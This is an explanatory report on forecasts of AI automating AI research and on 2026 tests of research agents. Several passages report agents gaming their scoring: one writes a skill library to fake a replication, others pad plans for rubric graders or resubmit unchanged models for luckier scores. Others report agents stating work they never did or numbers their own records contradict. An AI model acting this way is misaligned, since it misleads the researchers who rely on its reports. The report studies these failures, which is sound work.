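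Reinforcement learning (RL) adds practice. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. In one common version, the weight of an attempt depends on how its score compares with the others in its group:

weight = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose a model attempts a coding task eight times and passes the tests twice. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the model shifts towards what it did in the two passes. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same as the average, and the model learns nothing. If the tests pass attempts at random, the model shifts in a random direction.

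Reinforcement learning needs many tasks that the model sometimes solves, and scores that depend on how good each attempt was. Software projects often come with tests, so they provide both.

### What research lacks

Researchers mostly publish what worked. A paper on the text filter from the opening example would describe the final filter and how much it helped, but would probably leave out the filters that failed and the bug that deleted short documents. The reasons a paper gives can also mislead, because researchers often work them out only after seeing the results, as Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. A model that imitates papers learns to explain results but gets little practice at deciding what to try. Programmers leave out their dead ends too, but finished code is what a coding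 model has to learn to write.

Practicing research also takes much more computing power than practicing coding. If a company sets aside 1,000 graphics chips (GPUs) for 30 days, it has 720,000 GPU-hours. If a coding attempt takes one GPU for ten minutes, that allows about 4.3 million attempts. If a research attempt takes eight GPUs for a day (192 GPU-hours), it allows 3,750. With eight attempts per task, the company can practice on 540,000 coding tasks but fewer than 470 research tasks.

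Real experiments vary widely in how much compute they use. The 2,653 experiments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* used an average of 65 GPU-hours. Those on tuning a finished model to run faster used 16, and those on using RL to train a model to code used about 400. At an average of 65 GPU-hours, the company's compute for the month would be enough for about 11,000 experiments.

Research attempts are also harder to score. An experiment on eight GPUs can show within a day that a filter improved a small model, but the company wants to know whether it will improve a much larger one, and may not find out for months. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Paleka says research outcomes are sparse and come long after the idea.

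A company has records of its own failed runs, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* suggests how much such records can help. In one research setting, 13 models ranked proposed changes, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match with the real results. The best model scored 0.62 without reading any past experiments, and the worst scored 0.64 after reading 320. The models read the experiments but did not train on them.

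### Four cases for the step to a superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time for this step from what the first superhuman coder might still lack. The last column below gives their medians in calendar time, using the formula from the discussion of uplift, with uplift rising from 5 to 25 as in their forecast.

| What the company still needs | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) | Calendar time |
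|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 | None |
| New training environments that need no more compute than the coder's | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) | About 2 months |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) | About 6 months |
| The solution to a scientific problem | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) | About 6 months |

One possibility is that a great scientist differs from a great engineer mainly in knowledge, and that an AI coder already has the general skills, such as planning and noticing when it is stuck. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.

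The next two cases cover an AI coder whose practice tasks did not teach it research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest tasks such as replicating a paper, improving on the best known result, or predicting an experiment's outcome before it runs. Another task would be to have a model whose training data stops six months ago predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. These tasks might need no more compute than coding practice. But if the AI has to practise on large projects that would take a team years, each attempt might need far more, as in the example with 1,000 GPUs. The forecast allows no extra training compute, so the company would first have to find algorithms that reduce the compute such practice needs.

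Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that ground truth for research tasks seems "really hard" to get and that this could be a huge obstacle, but they give two reasons for not treating it as decisive. First, some research tasks have clear answers. Second, a superhuman coder must already have learned skills that are hard to score, such as writing clean code that does what the scientist in charge intended. The methods used to train those skills might also train research skills, with some extra work.

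The second reason applies only to a coder that meets the strict definition and can handle vague requests. A company whose AI still needs clear instructions and tests won't have that method.

In the last case, better practice tasks are not enough. The AI might need far more examples than a human scientist does, or might learn only from exact scores, and researchers would have to invent a new way to train it. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this work to take people years but not decades. They compare it to the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo, which mastered Go, to EfficientZero, which learned video games from a few hours of play.

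The comparison's main weakness is that every game in that series has an exact score. The series shows that researchers got better at training systems with a score, but it is weak evidence of how long they would need to learn to train systems without one.

The six months for this case also look too short. Uplift rises from 5 towards 25 mostly because the AI gains a researcher's skills, and here it cannot gain them until somebody solves the problem. If uplift stays at 5 until then, work that would take humans alone five years takes one year, and 15 years of work takes three. If a superhuman coder gives an uplift of only 2, the five years of work takes two and a half.

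Few of the forecasters expected the whole step to take that long. Four FutureSearch forecasters gave an aggregate estimate of 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their interval reached 2.1 years.

### Lambert's and Ruthenis's objections

Nathan Lambert, whom Newman quoted on the increasing complexity of training, thinks people expect too much of RL. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he explains why he does not expect AI 2027 to come true. AlphaGo could become far better than any person because everything it had to consider was on the board and the rules determined who had won. A few parts of AI research are like that, such as making a training program run faster, but Lambert does not think they limit progress.

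Lambert expects AI to become very good at rapid trial and error against a narrow score. That would improve each new model a little, but he thinks it would not produce the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3 or to scale up RL for OpenAI's o1. He cites what he calls a lucky find from Tülu 3, a project on training open models. His team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. An AI rewarded only for a higher mathematics score would have been unlikely to try those examples.

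Lambert also doubts that RL will spread quickly to many kinds of work. He thinks it will go more like robotics, where progress is a "slow grind" because each environment brings its own difficulties. He expected the RL of the time to keep improving search and coding.

Kokotajlo and Lifland partly agree with Lambert, since they give a 30% chance to an unsolved scientific problem, which includes the case where AI can learn only from exact scores. Lambert would presumably put much more weight on this case. But even if it were certain, by their estimates a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about a year after the superhuman coder, if the coder made research 5 times faster. Lambert's conclusion therefore also requires the coder to speed up research by less than that. He argues that it would, because he thinks research depends on looking through data and building intuitions, which faster coding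 does little to speed up.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on filtered artificial data, recordings of people it has paid to work through long tasks, and a growing set of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, predicted that an AI trained this way would not have the engineering skill or the research taste that the scenario gives Agent-2. He doubted the training method more than the date, and did not rule out that companies would be on course to automate AI research by early 2027.

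Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is compatible with part of this. It gives a 55% chance that the first superhuman coder will lack research skills because of how the company trained it. However, the scenario doesn't explain how OpenBrain scores Agent-2's research tasks, which makes Ruthenis's prediction hard to assess. Researchers have since tried several ways to score such tasks.

### Replicating published papers

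In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues made 310 practice tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and asked an agent to run the experiment and draw the figure. The agent had one hour on a seventh of a GPU, so it often had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the paper's claim. One attempt uses about 0.14 GPU-hours, slightly less than the ten-minute coding attempt above, though judging it and running the coding agent take additional compute.

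A good small experiment may produce a figure that looks different from the original, so a simple program can't score it. One AI model writes a rubric for each task, and another inspects the agent's code and scores five things, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent was honest. Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a coding agent running on GPT-5.5.

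On papers from scientific fields it had not trained on, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of tasks. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times did not close the gap, so Faraday apparently learned something hard to convey in a prompt.

Those scores come from the same AI judge that trained Faraday, so they are only as reliable as the judge. Falck and colleagues paid people with research training £150 a task, plus bonuses, to rank attempts from best to worst. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the judge's agreement with people was 0.19, and people's agreement with one another was 0.30. This means the judge and a person put about 60% of pairs in the same order, and two people about 65%. The expert rankings were therefore noisy as well as expensive, though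 agreement is probably higher on typical tasks, because these were the ones on which two versions of the judge disagreed most.

An agent can cheat by drawing the expected figure without doing the experiment. One paper tests whether a Minecraft agent can reuse skills it learned while exploring. In its best attempt to reproduce the experiment, Claude wrote the skill library itself, including skills that solved the test tasks, whereas Faraday ran the exploration and let the agent learn the skills. A judge that looked only at the figure could have rewarded Claude's shortcut, and an AI trained on that judge's scores would learn to take it more often.

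A model trained on replication learns to fill in missing details and to fit an experiment into a small budget. It does not learn to choose a question, because the original researchers have already chosen one and found a result worth publishing. The judge also preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 invented variations of published experiments, but Falck and colleagues had not checked that the judge works on such tasks. The method is decent evidence for Kokotajlo and Lifland's second case, since it needed new environments but little compute, though it covers only part of a researcher's job.

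### Predicting results the model cannot know

A prediction about an experiment has a clear right answer once somebody has run it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of them to predict which method had done better on a set of benchmarks. Training raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77% on 1,585 test pairs, each of which included a method published after the model's training data ended.

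In a comparison with human experts on 45 pairs, the system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact gave 27. With so few pairs, it is not clear that the system is better than a good expert, but there is little sign that it is worse.

Models could find shortcuts here too. Most papers report that their new method beats older ones, so a model might learn to pick whichever method sounds newer. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on which method was newer, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method made little difference. The system was slightly biased towards longer descriptions.

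Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model on a similar set of pairs, and it reached 77.1% accuracy, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. They also wanted the model to explain its choices, but when they rewarded only correct answers, it exploited the reward and wrote incomplete reasoning. This is easy with only two possible answers, because half of all guesses are right and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before them. They fixed the problem by first training the model on examples of good reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 71%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning gave only 48%. The models seem to learn which kinds of method win without learning to explain why, which would make their advice harder for a researcher to check.

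These predictions train a model to choose between ideas that others have already had. The ideas also come from published work, so they include few of the complete failures that a company would most like to avoid. Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas from a separate study of 35 projects.

The answer must also not be in the model's training data, because telling the model to ignore it does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares forecasts of real-world events from before and after models' training data ends, scoring them by the squared error of the probability, where lower is better. Human forecasters scored about the same on both sets, at 0.23 and 0.24. The models scored 0.24 on the later events, about what they would get by always answering 50%, but 0.11 on the earlier ones. Each new model's training data covers more of the past, so the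 usable public results are always recent and fairly few. A company's private experiments don't have this problem if it keeps them out of the general training data.

### Grading research plans

A cheaper method is to grade research plans without running the experiments. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of thousands of papers. The model being trained wrote a plan for each goal without seeing the criteria, and a copy of the original model graded it. In a 225-hour study, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the criteria.

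The model first raised its score by writing longer plans, which are likely to meet more criteria and which AI graders tend to favour anyway. The plans kept growing until Goel and colleagues limited their length. A model can also score well by repeating the goal if the goal already contains the answer, which may happen when the goal and the criteria come from the same part of a paper. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets, and reduced it to 3.7% by drawing the goals from each paper's background and the criteria from its methods and experiments.

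But criteria taken from a paper's methods favour plans that resemble the paper's approach. For example, one of the research goals Goel and colleagues use is to improve the instructions that AI models read before using software tools. The criteria include learning by trial and error and deciding when to stop revising, so a plan with a better approach that needed neither would lose marks. This training probably makes plans more complete and more careful, but it may discourage originality. It also does not test whether a plan would have worked.

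### Citations as a reward

Citations show which papers other researchers found useful, and they are available for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and period, making 720,341 pairs, and trained models to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. Training raised their larger model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the model did about as well on papers from 2025, after the training period. The gains were smaller but remained when they compared papers with similar authors, institutions or topics, so the model was not relying only on famous names.

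They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training had never learned from citations, the figure was 73%, so citations accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Nobody tested any of the ideas in an experiment.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained an idea generator in a similar way on more than 100,000 computer science papers. They call citations a noisy but scalable measure of influence. The noise matters more once a model is trained to pursue citations. Tong and colleagues' judge sees only titles and abstracts, so a model could earn a high reward by choosing a popular topic and writing an attractive abstract. Citations also take years to accumulate, and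 may reflect how many people work on a topic as much as the quality of the idea. For an AI company, an obscure trick that makes training 5% cheaper may be worth more than a heavily cited paper.

### Learning from recordings

Paleka proposes another source of data. Researchers do much of their work by typing, so a company could record it and train a model to imitate them. Unlike papers, the recordings would include dead ends. Anthropic's comparison of next steps already used this kind of material.

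*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a version with an AI in place of the researcher. GPT-5 works on machine learning problems, and a smaller model learns to reproduce GPT-5's recorded steps. This is an inexpensive way to pass skills from one model to another, but it cannot show whether recordings of people would teach a model skills that GPT-5 lacks.

A model trained only to imitate researchers has no reward to cheat, but it copies their mistakes along with their good decisions. It may also learn the actions without the reasons for them, since a recording of somebody stopping a run doesn't show what made them suspicious. To leave the bad decisions out of the training data, a company would first have to identify them, and in many cases that would require the results of experiments that nobody ran.

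Training on recordings, citations or rubrics also rewards only what people have done or admired. That may be enough for a superhuman AI researcher, which only has to match the best person's judgement and work much faster. AI 2027's next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, needs judgement far better than anyone's, so its training would have to reward good ideas that human experts would reject. Experiments can identify such ideas, but they average 65 GPU-hours each, so training on their results would again need much more compute.

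## AI agents tested on open-ended research

The simplest way to test whether an AI agent can do research is to give it a research question and look at the result. Several groups did this in 2026, and their tests differed in who chose the question, how much people helped, and how the quality of the work was judged.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so that agents could not look up the answers. An agent had to answer the question and write its own paper without seeing the original. A researcher who had worked on the original then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

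The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that developers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change in harmless ways.

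Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had its own computer, graphics chips, internet access and $3,000 of model use. People intervened three times, to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

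The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the personality paper 2 and the TabPFN paper 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to the reviewers' own early ideas, but that the agents handled setbacks badly. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial changes to the data. With over 100 hours left, it did not start again but wrote a paper arguing that TabPFN's internal workings offer no useful signal. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours.

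A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents had good criticism but did not turn it into better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews like these could provide the training signal that research lacks. But both papers deserved rejection, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

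### What two rejections can show

Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents succeed. An agent whose papers deserved acceptance half the time would still be rejected twice in a row one time in four. The logs are better evidence, because Kirgis and colleagues saw similar mistakes in all five runs, though two were early trials without extended reasoning. In the last run, they gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in that it found a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent its $3,000 budget in a little over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had too little left to test the best one properly.

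Some features of the test counted against the agents. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to hand in a paper even if they had failed, which may have encouraged the weak negative result. They also had only six days, while the original researchers took months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, and the agents' unspent budgets are evidence for that view. But nobody gave a skilled person the same question and six days, so it is hard to know how bad a score of 2 is.

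Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for thinking runaway AI progress unlikely. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity, reasoned poorly or became attached to one idea too early. Telling the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had done enough, did not help, which suggests that the problem is not only that they stop exploring too soon.

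### Ten alignment failures with a score

A month later, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley reported a much better result for agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They studied ten ways a model can behave contrary to its developers' intentions, such as sycophancy, where it gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and jailbreaks, where it obeys a disguised harmful request.

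For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's methods and scores, and repeated the cycle with new proposals.

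Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% after, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, though its ordinary average would be 0.33. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

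For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas on seven of the ten failures. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen's team implemented the 30 ideas they submitted. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

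That comparison is very uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not call it direct. The people had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. This may mean that first attempts usually fail, for people as well as agents.

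Another of their experiments, which bears on research taste, compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. Another possible explanation is that the starting point hardly matters when an agent can test an idea in half an hour, see the score and try again. Ideas can matter more elsewhere. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), replacing an agent's own ideas with ideas formed separately changed the outcome, even though the same agent carried them out.

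Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to a company's real work. They had Claude Sonnet 5 agents train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agents tested over 50 sets of training data, and the best set brought the model's score to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The audit covers only those failures, but the experiment is evidence that agents can do a useful part of building a frontier model when a program can score the result.

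People still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to problems without a benchmark, or to failures that appear only after days of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the danger in such cases, which is that people and their agents may miss the same errors in alignment research that is hard to check, and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

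### Making training code faster

Anthropic's most striking figures come from an even more tightly defined task. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025. Clark, whose case for automation comes below, reports that the average speedup rose to 16.5 times in November and 30 times in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April.

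That is a doubling every two to three months. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster, but Anthropic has not published what a person could achieve with more time. It also warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not measure how much faster real training would go. The models can still be compared with each other because they all started from the same code.

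In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the nearly perfect score was a poor guide to what a company would gain.

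### Separating the question from the work

Two tests from October 2026 split research roughly in half. In one, people supplied the question and agents did everything else. In the other, agents chose what to test and a separate agent ran the experiments.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists supplied 15, largely in physics, chemistry and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. For each, they received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues relaunched agents that stopped too early.

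None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records. The strict standard partly explains why no paper passed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), another study of the same papers, explains that one failed item is enough to fail a whole group of conditions. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions would meet all of them only 36% of the time. The integrity failures are still serious, because a researcher who cannot trust the reported numbers has to check all of them.

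Kirgis and colleagues found no such dishonesty in their runs. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for attempts to make a paper more appealing by misrepresenting the evidence, whereas Lee and colleagues' conditions cover any mismatch between the paper and the records.

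In the second test, from *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. The model set a success threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance of reaching it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then carried out each experiment, including those ranked last, in at most 45 minutes on one chip. Three AI auditors judged the results.

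The auditors considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Kanke had asked the models to list obvious follow-ups from each paper alone, and 44% of the proposals matched an item on these lists. For one paper, all four of the larger models wrote down the same check first, individually and as teams.

The models were not as good at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model wrote down first. Their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals. So an agent's own reading and searching apparently did little to improve its judgement.

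All of Kanke's auditors were AI models, which may value the kind of experiment that other models propose, so human scientists might rate the 194 experiments differently. The experiments were also small, and an agent that picks well among 45-minute tests could still pick badly when a single experiment uses a month's worth of computing.

Agents that choose their own questions seem to produce careful but unsurprising work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers judged five papers by such agents. They gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the design of the study.

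### Clark's case for automated engineering

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter, that AI could already automate large parts of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. He thought it was not yet clear how much of AI research could be automated, but still put the chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

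Much of Clark's evidence comes from benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. Looking at the trend helps if the flaws differ between benchmarks, but these benchmarks all rely on results that a program or a fixed answer can check, so adding more of them does not show how AI does when no such check exists.

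Clark also argues, without relying on benchmarks, that most progress comes from scaling systems up and repairing them, a view shared by Anthropic, whose document he co-wrote. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas but may not need them, though it would progress more slowly without them. If Clark is right, AI companies only occasionally need the kind of open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues tested. The researchers admit that they do not know how much frontier development depends on it.

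Anthropic gives an example of the kind of repair Clark means. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. But it is easy to tell when a crash has been fixed. If a scaled-up model merely learns less than expected, someone has to decide which explanation to test and when to give up on it, and the agents in the TabPFN runs made these decisions badly.

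*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, an undated post by a researcher who worked on the coding abilities of Google's PaLM 2, gives a more everyday view. The researcher asks each new model to re-implement an old workshop paper of about 500 lines of code. The program evolves 3D shapes and uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well each shape matches a word such as "elephant". Models can now start from a one-line request and a link to the paper, but they still failed in several ways:

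- They had trouble downloading and using CLIP.
- When debugging, they followed false leads or made wrong assumptions to get around a failure.
- They could not reliably judge by eye whether the shapes looked right.
- They had not come up with simple, neat ideas like the one behind the paper.

The researcher expected companies to solve all but the last of these problems within the year, and thought the last might not matter much for automated research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled much harder software than this, so the first problem may no longer apply. The second seems more likely to persist, since many papers in *Into the Unknown* contained claims that the agent's records did not support.

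### Whether checkable work fell first

Critics predicted that AI would master research tasks that have a clear score well before the rest of research. For each of the main tests, the table shows what feedback agents had while they worked and what people achieved on the same task.

| Test | Feedback during the work | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Training-code speedup | Running time and correctness checks | 4 times faster in four to eight hours; the best AI reached 52 |
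| Weak model supervising a strong one | Progress along a fixed scale | 23% in a week; agents reached 97% |
| Ten alignment failures | Benchmark scores after each attempt | Behind the agents on all seven failures compared, with one attempt per idea |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI reviews of drafts | No one tried it within the same limits |
| Lee and colleagues | A list of conditions, but no score | No human comparison |
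| Kanke | None before the agent ranked its ideas | No human comparison |

The agents did best in the three tests that gave them a score to improve, as the critics expected. But those were also the only three tests that compared them with a human result. The other tests required agents to meet a fixed standard or satisfy a judge, and people working under the same limits might often have failed too. In METR's SWE-bench study, maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes when they did not know who had written them. The difference between the two groups of tests is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

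Even when a program can score the work, agents can fall well behind human researchers. On PostTrainBench, agents train small language models to do better on a given benchmark. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, against 51% for versions that AI companies had trained themselves, though the companies' staff presumably had far more time and computing power.

The order in which AI acquires research skills does little to settle the argument about AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, like their critics, expected AI to automate implementation before selection, and for the same reason. The two sides disagree about how long it will take to automate selection once implementation is automated.

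The best evidence of progress on research integrity comes from *Into the Unknown*. Claude Opus 5 met the integrity conditions on none of its 15 papers, and its successor, Opus 5.5, met them on four. GPT-5.6 Sol met them on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. Astra also judged the papers, so its own result may be too high, but that would not explain Claude's gain. With 15 papers per model, chance could account for part of either gain. Meeting the integrity conditions means only that the reported work is trustworthy, and no model has yet met both these and a scientist's other conditions on the same paper.

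Models also seem to be getting better at choosing experiments, though the evidence is weaker. In Kanke's test, about three in five experiments from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. Of these sound, valuable and new experiments, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of those that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. These results somewhat support the AI Futures Project's assumption that taste improves with general ability. However, the reviewers more often recommended a larger study for experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the most original proposals were not the ones they most wanted to pursue.

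*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (November 2026) had agents propose ideas from the literature behind existing papers, then used a checklist to compare those ideas with what the human researchers had done. The ideas scored 0.15 on average, and the best idea for each paper averaged 0.29. Agents also matched the researchers poorly on experimental set-ups and on which methods to compare against, but did better at writing up findings they already had. A low score does not prove that an idea was bad, because a good researcher might have taken a different route, but the agents were again weakest at choosing what to do.

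AI companies seem to divide the work in much the same way. In a 2026 assessment that Kanke cites, METR looked at agents inside four frontier companies and saw no sign that any company let agents choose its research or decide its spending.

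## How the authors changed their forecast in reply

The AI Futures Project published four revised forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026. The first put the automation of coding years later than AI 2027's model had, and the other three moved the dates earlier again. The critics were partly responsible for the first change, while the later ones came mostly from new measurements of AI.

### Speedups before the superhuman coder

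One of titotal's objections in June 2025 was that the simulation makes AI's early speedups to research, those before a superhuman coder exists, grow exponentially as the AI crosses the gaps, a curve that does not fit the past. These speedups remove about half of the distance in Lifland's version of the forecast.

By Lifland's numbers, when AI saturates RE-Bench, algorithmic progress goes about 1.3 times as fast as in 2024, and after another 42.5 months' worth of progress it goes 8.5 times as fast. Tracing the same curve back by 42.5 months implies that algorithmic progress in about 2022 would have gone at a fifth of its 2024 speed. That is hard to believe, since people did nearly all the research in both years.

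titotal also criticised the accelerating version of the time-horizon trend, which reaches a horizon of any length within 45 months. The starting point makes no difference to that limit, so an AI that could only do one-second tasks would reach an unlimited horizon as soon as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found mistakes, but not that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They had a point, because removing the early speedups altogether would delay Lifland's median under the benchmarks-and-gaps method by less than two years. Still, a delay of that size would matter a great deal to a scenario tied to a particular year.

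Lifland later described a related mistake to AXRP. The old model treated an uplift of 2 as twice the progress, even though discoveries get harder to make.

Suppose a company's research effort doubles every year because it hires people and buys chips, and this produces steady progress. Now suppose AI permanently doubles everyone's output. Progress is twice as fast at first, but the company uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. If the company has done 1 unit of research in total when the AI arrives, then *t* years later it has done 2 × 2ᵗ − 1 units instead of 2ᵗ.

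| Years after AI doubles output | Speed of progress compared with no AI | Lead over a company without AI | Lead if progress had stayed twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | None | None |
| 1 | 1.33 | 7 months | 1 year |
| 2 | 1.14 | 10 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.07 | 11 months | 3 years |

The lead never exceeds a year. For progress to stay twice as fast, uplift would have to double again every year. A model that counts a modest uplift as a lasting increase in speed overstates early AI's contribution.

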